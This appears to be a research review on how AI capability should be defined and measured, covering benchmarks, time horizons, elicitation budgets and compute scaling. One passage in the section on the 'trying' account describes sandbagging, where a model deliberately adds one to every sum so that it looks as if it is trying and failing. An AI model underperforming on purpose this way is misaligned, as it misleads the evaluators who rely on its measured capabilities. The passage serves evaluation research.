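Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that the same distinction between performance and competence should apply to machines. Infants drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats than at one in which the object rests on a surface, which suggests they know that things fall. Allowing for such obstacles can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers tried teaching sign language to one named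 Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf apply this reasoning to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions". They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence. One of their examples is a study by Hu and Frank of whether models track grammar. Asking a model which of two sentences was better English often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to each. The question required an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that a model may fail a test of whether it can track other people's false beliefs only because it can't answer in the required format.

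It is hard to decide which demands of a task are separate from the capability it is meant to test. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Performance fell when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and they concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do poorly unless they can run code. The models may have the competence if counting is only an obstacle, but they lack at least some of it if counting is part of reasoning about an unfamiliar alphabet. More scores on the same puzzles won't settle this, because the disagreement is over what the puzzles measure.

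A description of a model's "ideal conditions" also has to specify how many steps of computation the model gets. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer that has to answer at once cannot solve many problems that need sequential reasoning, but each extra token it writes expands, in theory, what it can compute. Millière and Rathkopf describe this extra computation as revealing a latent competence. However, the model could not have had a mechanism for solving those problems at once, so the competence belongs to the model running for enough steps.

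### What the model would do if it tried

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem about people. A sleeping pianist can still play the piano, in the sense that she would play if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*

They begin with the view, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some conditions. The long prompt provides such conditions, so the model in the example counts as able to do the task. But a model told to output 57 whatever the user asks would also answer 23 + 34 correctly, without adding.

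Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model has a capability if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as being directed at the task. They call such output "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. They suggest testing for it by changing the input and watching the output. If the tester replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding should change its answer to 58. If the tester rewords the question to ask for "the sum of" the two numbers, the answer should stay the same. The model that was told to say 57 fails the first check. The tester discards answers that don't count as attempts, measures how often the rest are right, and repeats this under several sets of conditions.

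On this account, the arithmetic model would have the capability as long as its answers under the long prompt depend on the numbers in each problem. Its poor results with the short prompt wouldn't be evidence that it lacks the capability.

This account is useful for safety because it distinguishes being unwilling from being unable. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries, not how it performs when it does. Their test is less effective at detecting sandbagging. A model that deliberately added one to every sum would respond to changes in the numbers but not to changes in the wording, so it would appear to be trying and failing.

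They also discuss a harder case, in which training works so well that no prompt will ever get the model to attempt the task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can. One possible amendment is to require that the attempt be practically available to the model. They would measure this by the probability that the model produces an output of the right kind, given an input and a set of background conditions, so the account again depends on conditions.

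Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it, and leave the second question for other work. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware using a model that can't write malware itself. Safety policies are mostly about what users can do with a model.

### Capability as a function of conditions

A more direct approach is to write the conditions down. Spelled out, the success rate *p*(*m*, *c*) from the first section becomes

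*p*(*m*, *b*, *t*, *u*, *e*),

where *b* is the compute budget, *t* the prompt, tools and scaffold, *u* the user and *e* the environment. The model in the example has no single success rate. It has one of 20% with one value of *t* and one of 80% with another.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines capability, for tasks whose steps depend on earlier ones, as three separate probabilities that a model completes a step. The first applies when the experimenter supplies correct results for the earlier steps, the second when the experimenter supplies corrupted results, and the third when the experimenter does not intervene.

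The boundary between *m* and the conditions is not obvious. Harding and Sharadin define the model as only the core function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token, so the procedure for choosing a token from those scores is part of the conditions. They regard this boundary as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that anything held constant across all evaluations can count as part of the model.

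A defender of the stock picture can accept that conditions matter, as long as they affect every model in the same way. Suppose that

*p*(*m*, *c*) = *g*(*θ*<sub>*m*</sub> + *δ*<sub>*c*</sub>),

where *θ* is the model's fixed amount of capability, *δ* measures how favourable the conditions are, and *g* is an increasing function. Better conditions then raise every model's score, but the order of the models never changes. Now add a second model, with these invented success rates:

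| Conditions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 20% | 35% |
| Short prompt and calculator | 45% | 50% |
| Long prompt | 80% | 60% |
| Long prompt and calculator | 95% | 70% |

The calculator helps A less with the long prompt than with the short one. The formula could account for this if *g* levels off near 100%. The change in order is a bigger problem, because the first row requires B to have more capability than A and the third requires B to have less.

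How often real models change places like this is an empirical question, but Harding and Sharadin give a reason to expect that some do. Models differ in design and training, so it would be surprising if the same prompt suited all of them equally well. They therefore think a fair comparison should find the best conditions for each model instead of giving every model the same prompt.

As the usual view holds, something stays the same while a model's weights do. It is a whole function rather than a single quantity, and a test samples that function at a few points.

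### Why an unlimited maximum is empty

There is a natural way to turn the function back into a single quantity, which is to take its highest value:

*C*\*(*m*) = max *p*(*m*, *c*) over all conditions *c*.

A model's maximum success rate across conditions depends only on the model. Treating capability as this maximum explains why a test gives a lower bound, and it matches the view that Harding and Sharadin attribute to practitioners. If "reliably" means at least 90% of the time, there are conditions in which the model reliably succeeds exactly when its maximum is at least 90%.

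"All conditions" includes too much. It covers prompts that contain the answer and scaffolds in which a stronger model or a human expert does the work. With such a helper, any model that can copy text reaches 100% on every task the helper can do, so the maximum score no longer distinguishes a weak model from a strong one.

Unlimited compute causes the same trouble. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. If it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the correct answer is five tokens long, it will need about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> attempts on average. With unlimited attempts and a program that checks answers, it will almost certainly solve the problem.

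Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. With enough additional training, the original model contributes little more than its architecture. Its maximum performance under unlimited fine-tuning therefore describes what somebody could train rather than what the original model can do.

One could try to exclude these cases by rule. Harding and Sharadin's condition about trying is meant to exclude prompts that give away the answer. But a scaffold could work out each answer and paste it into the prompt. The pasted answer would then change with the problem, so the model would seem to be responding to the problem. A tester could expose the copying by changing the problem and leaving the old answer in place, but would first have to judge which part of the input is the problem and which is help. For very complex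 scaffolds, Harding and Sharadin suggest treating the model and scaffold together as a new model.

These exclusions are reasonable if we want to know what the model itself computes. They are much less helpful for judging what harm someone could do with it, because a cyberattack works equally well whether the model or the scaffold performed the difficult steps.

The better solution is to limit the conditions to those that someone could actually pay for:

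*C*(*m*, *R*) = max *p*(*m*, *c*) over conditions *c* that cost no more than *R*.

Here *R* is a list of resources, such as money, compute, time, expertise and access to other models. UNIFORM is no longer a problem, since nobody has the resources for 10<sup>23</sup> attempts. Fine-tuning counts as long as the actor has the resources for it. Harding and Sharadin similarly propose measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the compute needed for fine-tuning. If very little fine-tuning is enough, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability.

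We can also use a budget to answer the question about the arithmetic problems. The model can solve 80% of them for a user who knows to ask for the steps and can write three worked examples, and 20% for a user who can't. To learn how much the model contributes, we also need to know how many problems the same user could solve without it, because someone who can write good worked examples may not need much help.

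The result is a ceiling for each budget, and even these ceilings move, since the same thousand dollars will probably buy more next year.

### Gains that come from outside the model

The parts of the function other than *m* can improve separately. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts these improvements into three main kinds and adds three that may become important later.

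| Gain | What improves the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | More compute while the model works | Longer reasoning, or many attempts in parallel |
| Systems | Prompts, tools, scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning | Big Sleep, a Google system that gives a model a code browser and a debugger |
| Asset | Restricted resources that developers and testers lack | Classified data, or software flaws that a government keeps secret |
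| Embodiment (later) | Sensors and motors | A robot that a language model controls |
| Continual learning (later) | Changes to the model during use | A model that keeps updating its weights |
| Diffusion (later) | Many systems interacting | A failure that spreads among trading agents |

The kinds often combine. An AI system that looks for security flaws may use a debugger to understand a program and extra compute to test many possible attacks.

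"Non-model" is a slightly misleading name, because narrow fine-tuning and continual learning both change the weights and so create a new model by Harding and Sharadin's way of counting. Goemans and colleagues seem to mean improvement that happens after the developer's own pre-training and standard post-training. That makes sense for governance, since it separates what the developer can test before release from what other people do afterwards. Diffusion fits the function least well, because it depends on how many other systems are running and how they interact.

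The taxonomy is most useful for seeing what a tester can imitate. Testers can buy more compute, and Goemans and colleagues think inference gains are the most promising to forecast. Scaffolds are harder to anticipate, and once somebody publishes a good one, others can copy it freely. Restricted assets are the hardest, because testers usually can't get them and may not know what they are, but very few actors have them.

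Goemans and colleagues call a model's absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". They report that developers are moving towards a different question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" Instead of ruling that GPT-5.6 Sol is below Critical, a developer would claim, for instance, that no group with ten million dollars and ten skilled hackers could use Sol to build a working attack of that kind within a year. Such a claim is harder to establish, but it is much clearer what would prove it wrong. It must also specify a success rate, since one working attack in a thousand attempts may be enough. Goemans and colleagues admit that even with this standard, developers may not foresee everything that people will do with their models.

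One objection is that the base model still limits what anyone can build with it. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known systems gains, including Big Sleep's, came from systems using models at or near the frontier. If a weak model in an excellent scaffold is still weak, then we can learn most of what we need to know by testing the model alone.

They reply that more people may become able to do something dangerous even if frontier models remain the most capable. As the capabilities available to anyone improve, more actors can reach a given level of harm. They want to supplement model testing with other kinds of oversight, not replace it, and claim only that the relative value of testing may fall.

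The reply is sensible but doesn't refute the objection, because it mostly changes the question from how capable the best system is to how many people can build one that is good enough. But the objection doesn't show that capability is a fixed stock either, since a model can limit every system built on it and still perform very differently from one system to another. Goemans and colleagues also suggest that simple tools matter less as models improve, while complex scaffolds can matter more. If so, the base model is very important, but its contribution isn't a fixed amount that we can measure once and add to everything else. The strength of the objection depends on how much performance rises when someone keeps the model fixed and spends more on everything around it.

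## Statistical studies that find a common ability across models

Models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions, usually do well on others, and a single number for each model is enough to predict many of its scores fairly accurately. This is the best evidence for the view that capability is a fixed hidden quantity, because it is roughly what we would expect if models held different amounts of the same thing. If a model's success rates on different tasks were unrelated, we could not use its mathematics score to predict its coding score.

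### One factor behind many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor influences people's results on many mental tests. Researchers now use factor analysis to look for a similar factor in language models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this method as a way to separate the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test.

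*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared scores on six benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, and all 15 pairs were positively correlated. For the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variance. Another 7% came from a contrast between school arithmetic and short coding tasks on one side and harder mathematics and science on the other.

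To see what 90% means, suppose that *k* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree *r*. The largest component then explains a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

Even if five tests were unrelated, the first principal component would still explain 20% of the variance in their scores. But for it to explain 90%, the tests would need a very high correlation with each other, about 0.88.

Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one factor that explained almost 70%, but up to three factors exceeded what random data would produce, so the researchers kept three.

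Earlier studies also disagreed about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found three correlated factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Another early analysis attributed 65.6% of the variance to one factor. The number of factors depends partly on the tests and the method, but in all these studies, scores on different tests share much of their variance.

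The percentages also depend on which models the researchers include. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 16 because both grow with age, but the correlation is much weaker among ten-year-olds. Similarly, a sample that mixes small old models with large new ones will have a strong common factor if newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. The percentages may also be high because the tests are too similar. The study of 156 models interprets its 75% partly as a sign that popular benchmarks keep measuring the same thing.

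### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Factor analysis usually starts from whole test scores. Item-response models, which come from human testing, can start from single questions. They give the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula first subtracts the difficulty from the ability, then multiplies the difference by *a*, and finally converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%.

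Take two questions of difficulty 1, one sharp (*a* = 2) and one blunt (*a* = 0.5):

| Model's ability *θ* | Sharp question | Blunt question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

Statisticians can't observe *θ* directly, so they estimate it from the model's answers. Suppose a model gets a question of difficulty 0 right and one of difficulty 2 wrong, both with *a* = 1. If its ability were 1, the probability of this pair of results would be 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. If its ability were 0 or 2, it would be 0.50 × 0.88, or 0.44. The best estimate is therefore 1, though two answers hardly distinguish it from 0 or 2. With many models and questions, a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the answers.

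Some test scores need adjusting because models can guess correctly. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI subtracted the guessing rate from a model's accuracy, then divided by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing rate. On a four-option test where the highest achievable score is 100%, 40% correct becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20%.

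The item-response formula has the same form as the previous section's defence of the stock picture, except that it uses how difficult the question is instead of how favourable the conditions are. It therefore also implies that the models always rank in the same order.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. They treat each benchmark as if it were one question:

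score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope. Their data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so more than four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. The method can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took. This is useful because old models score near zero on new benchmarks and new models score near 100% on old ones.

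The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the scores it gives. Multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by that constant doesn't change the scores either. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale, and they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. The formula converts these to WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

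The published index uses different numbers. As *Frontier Lag* explains, it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, which leave out Astra, include these values:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
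| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 156.2 | 153.8–158.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 158.9 | 156.4–161.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The intervals for Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so the index doesn't show which is best. It places Sol above Luna with some confidence. This modestly supports OpenAI's decision to extend its ruling on Sol to the two smaller models, since a model that is weaker on most tests is probably weaker at hacking too.

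Ho and colleagues found that the fitted formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. Their capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62%.

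Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variance. One was general capability, and he called the other "Claudiness", meaning good coding combined with poor vision and mathematics. Two models can therefore rank in a different order on different benchmarks, which wouldn't happen if a single ability determined their scores.

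Part of the common factor probably comes from the amount of computation that developers use in training. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which estimate the effect of training compute from models that already exist, so nobody has to train a new series for the purpose. Ho and colleagues fit a relationship of this kind:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute and *b* reflects the quality of the training methods. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, *k* averaged 0.168. Ten times as much compute would then add 0.168 × 2.303, or about 0.39, to *C*. That is more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate is rough, since each generation supplied only four models and *k* varied from 0.12 to 0.20.

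### Profiles of several abilities

We can't tell from a model's high average score which questions it will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. That score barely helps us predict the model's answer to a particular problem, even one we know is very easy.

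The study introduces rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make. Eleven are cognitive (logical reasoning, for example), five concern areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the question is. Ratings for each demand run from 0 to 5 or more. In one well-known puzzle, someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, and the question is where she will look for it. This question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

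For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues then plotted success against the level of each demand and read an ability from each curve. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question's demand is 4. Adding another model to the study wouldn't change these abilities, but it could change every estimate in the ECI.

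Zhou and colleagues also trained a small prediction program on the demand levels and each model's past results. It predicted success on individual questions better than programs that worked from the text of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks. Predicting new results is harder than fitting old scores, so this is good evidence that models have fairly stable strengths and weaknesses. But it supports a profile of many abilities more than a single general ability. Some abilities also vary with how a model works. Knowledge depended mostly on the model's size, while models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, understanding other people.

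### How researchers fit a time horizon

An ability score of 161 means little to most people. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead reports how long humans take on tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Its current set contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Typically about four engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate.

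Each AI system also attempts the tasks, usually several times. METR then fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*,

where *p* is the probability of success and *t* the human time in minutes. At 50% the left side is zero, so log<sub>2</sub> *t* = *α*/*β*. If *α* is 6 and *β* is 1, the horizon is 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64 minutes. At 80% the left side is 1.39, and the horizon is 2<sup>4.61</sup>, or about 24 minutes. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon a great deal, although the system is the same.

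This is an item-response model, except that it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people instead of estimating it from how AI systems perform. This makes the result much easier to understand, but only if difficulty for AI rises at a steady rate with the time people need.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line relating human time to difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for AI than one that takes 3. Raising an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

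To check that the bend was real, they repeatedly fitted the curve to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Their predictions were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new horizon estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems the two methods gave nearly the same estimates, so the bend is mainly a problem when comparing older systems with each other or with newer ones.

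Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's published horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be very good at showing a common ability in software tasks, but less reliable at expressing it in minutes.

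It is unclear whether this ability matters outside METR's tasks. METR found that human time predicted AI success poorly on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant work. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that human time has a consistent meaning. They also warn that the line may bend again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the current set.

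One number for the system and one for the task also don't fully explain the results. If each attempt were an independent draw with the success rate predicted by a curve like METR's, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Part of the gap arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian still needed an extra term for results that depend on the particular combination of system and task.

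*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another re-analysis of METR's data, makes a related point about why systems fail. The horizon curve alone can't establish that a system has some chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, though a success rate that falls as tasks get longer might suggest it. Repeated runs can help. Suppose two systems each succeed on half of all hour-long tasks. One has an even chance on every task, and the other always solves the same half and never the rest. They have the same horizon, but if both try every task twice, the first will succeed both times on 25% of tasks and the second on 50%. An attacker using the first system would almost certainly succeed within ten attempts, while with the second a task that failed once would keep failing.

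### From a common factor to a stock

These studies mostly measure each model under one set of conditions, or a few similar ones. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself in a consistent way, but the scaffold generally differs between models in the scores it collects from elsewhere. Where a setting makes an obvious difference, it often becomes part of the model's name. Ho and colleagues' list includes "o3-high" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)", so each estimate describes a model at a certain level of effort. The fit does not limit how much the estimate would change at a different level.

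An ability scale also has no natural unit or zero, whereas a barrel of oil is a fixed amount and an empty field contains zero barrels. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapted Epoch's method to computer-science research tasks and gave the model Kimi K2.7, running in its own coding software, a score of zero. That score doesn't mean that the model can do nothing. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

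So the index can't be used to work out how many times more capable one model is than another. GPT-5's score is 1.7 times GPT-4's on Ho and colleagues' original scale and 1.2 times on the published scale. Their formula for converting capability into a time horizon, exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, so the same gap becomes a factor of 48. The order of the models is more robust. *Frontier Lag* repeated its analysis with two other measures, one of them based on a public chatbot ranking, and the direction of two main results stayed the same.

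The common factor describes differences between models, so it may not correspond to anything inside each one. With only one model, there would be nothing to correlate. Suppose models learn thousands of separate skills and more training improves nearly all of them. Any two broad tests would then rank the models similarly, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though no model had a single general ability. The scores alone can't distinguish this case from one in which such an ability exists.

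A common factor can also miss skills that most benchmarks don't test. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R^3-Bench*, gave models six problems at a time with a shared budget of tokens or tool actions. The budget was 20% or 80% of what each model used without a limit. They also ran the problems separately and worked out how many answers the model could have got right with the best division of the budget. With tools and the smaller budget, GPT-5.5 missed 63% of the abstract-reasoning answers it could have got right, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed 3%. The two models were less than two points apart on the ECI.

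The index didn't predict these losses in general either. Pairs of models within 3 points of each other differed by 9.6 to 21.0 percentage points in the share they missed, and pairs more than 4 points apart differed by 12.0 to 19.2. This is suggestive but not very strong evidence against the index. The ten pairs come from only five models, all fairly recent. The comparison also measures each model against its own results on single problems, which removes much of the general ability that the index is meant to capture. Some budgets were also extremely small. In the tests without tools, GPT-5.5's smaller budget, divided equally, came to 38 tokens per mathematics problem. Still, a long cyberattack requires decisions about which leads to pursue and when to give up, and a model's score on ordinary benchmarks may be a poor measure of how well it makes them.

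Defenders of these indices can reply that a summary can be useful even if it doesn't measure a single underlying thing. A consumer price index, for example, roughly predicts what next month's shopping will cost, although it only summarizes many separate prices. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. They say they chose one because it was the simplest approach and they wanted to see whether it would be informative. *From Benchmarks to Skills* likewise describes its comparison with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

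This reply seems right, and it leaves most uses of the indices intact. Sol's score of 161 is a good reason to expect it to beat Luna on the next ordinary benchmark. But the score is a poor guide to what an attacker could get from Sol with a scaffold that wasn't used in the underlying tests, just as a price index is a poor guide to the lowest price a determined shopper could find.

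## Experiments that change the conditions and keep the model fixed

The direct way to test whether capability depends on conditions is to change the conditions while keeping the model's weights fixed. If capability were a fixed quantity, the score would stay about the same. Researchers have changed the amount of computation, the harness and the rule for counting successes, and a laboratory trial gives indirect evidence about the effect of changing the user.

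### Larger compute budgets

The most thorough study of compute is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (clinical reasoning) and Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields). It also reused AISI's results on 71 hacking puzzles and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Those results added six more models, for a total of twelve.

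On the five main benchmarks, every model worked in the same simple scaffold and could use 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary (compaction). It could submit up to 999 answers, but the software ended the run if a second model judged that the first kept submitting the same answer.

Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without it, except in cybersecurity, where all runs used feedback. With feedback, the model was told whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

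Under both conditions, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. This overstates how useful runs without feedback are to the many users who can't check which answer is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in those runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

They then compared each model's score at the budget that published tests usually allow with its score at the largest budget. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing the average gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

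| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

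TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because its budget grew by less than half. Relative to the increase in budget, its scores rose almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. The usual budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are also the top of a range. Some published SWE-Bench Pro tests stop at the equivalent of about 473,000 tokens and may understate scores by more than 0.3 points. HealthBench is the clearest case of a score that barely changes with budget, since 625 times as many tokens added a third of a point.

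The average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems. It amounts to about one and a half problems per model, and the reported spread around it was 11.0 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so much of the benefit of a long run came from being told that an answer was wrong.

### Whether the scores had stopped rising

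If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, the test has found only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measured the remaining growth as

*g*<sub>cap</sub> = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2,

where *y* is the average score reached by a given number of tokens and "cap" is the largest budget. Suppose a model scores 60% after 5 million tokens and 63% after 10 million. Since log<sub>10</sub> 2 is about 0.30, the remaining growth is 3/0.30, or 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers call growth weak if it is below 1 point, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

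By this measure, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench and for all ten that attempted the hacking puzzles, even though the puzzles allowed 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, scores for all six models had levelled off within the usual budget. On The Last Ones, scores were still rising for three of the five models that attempted it. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one.

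The threshold is very sensitive to single results when a benchmark is small. A FrontierMath curve for one feedback condition averages only 60 runs, so one late success raises the score by 1.7 points and the growth measure by 5.5. This makes it hard to say which models had levelled off on FrontierMath. The evidence from the hacking puzzles is stronger because there were more tasks and every model was still improving. Extending any of these curves to untested budgets still requires further assumptions.

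### Why small budgets can understate newer models more

A newer model might score higher because it solves new tasks, uses fewer tokens or succeeds more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues separated these possibilities into three measures:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs.
- Efficiency is how few tokens it needs for the tasks within its reach.
- Reliability is how often it solves those tasks across repeated runs.

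A model has gained reach if it used to fail a task every time and now solves it in two runs out of five, and it has gained reliability if it later solves the task in all five.

Most of the improvement came from reach and reliability. From the oldest model to the newest, the fitted chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking puzzles and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark in the analysis except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking puzzles, but token use did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

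On several benchmarks, the tasks that models could solve only with a larger budget were mostly hard ones. A hard task often takes a long run, so a small budget may end the run before the newer model's advantage appears. Suppose an old model's score rises from 20% to 25% when its budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while a new model's score rises from 30% to 55%. A tester who uses only the small budget will measure the new model's lead as 10 points instead of 30.

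Real scores followed this pattern on some benchmarks. On the hacking puzzles, newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. This tendency was weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and nearly absent on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Most of these comparisons involve only six models from two developers, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that the newer models may have seen some of the FrontierMath problems in training.

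Separate attempts had the opposite effect. The researchers estimated the effect of splitting the largest budget into ten shorter, independent runs and counting the best result. Newer models tended to gain less from this than older ones on all five main benchmarks, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. A test with a small budget may therefore understate newer models' capability more, while a test that allows only one attempt may understate that of older models more, so evaluators can't apply the same correction to every model.

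### The same model in two harnesses

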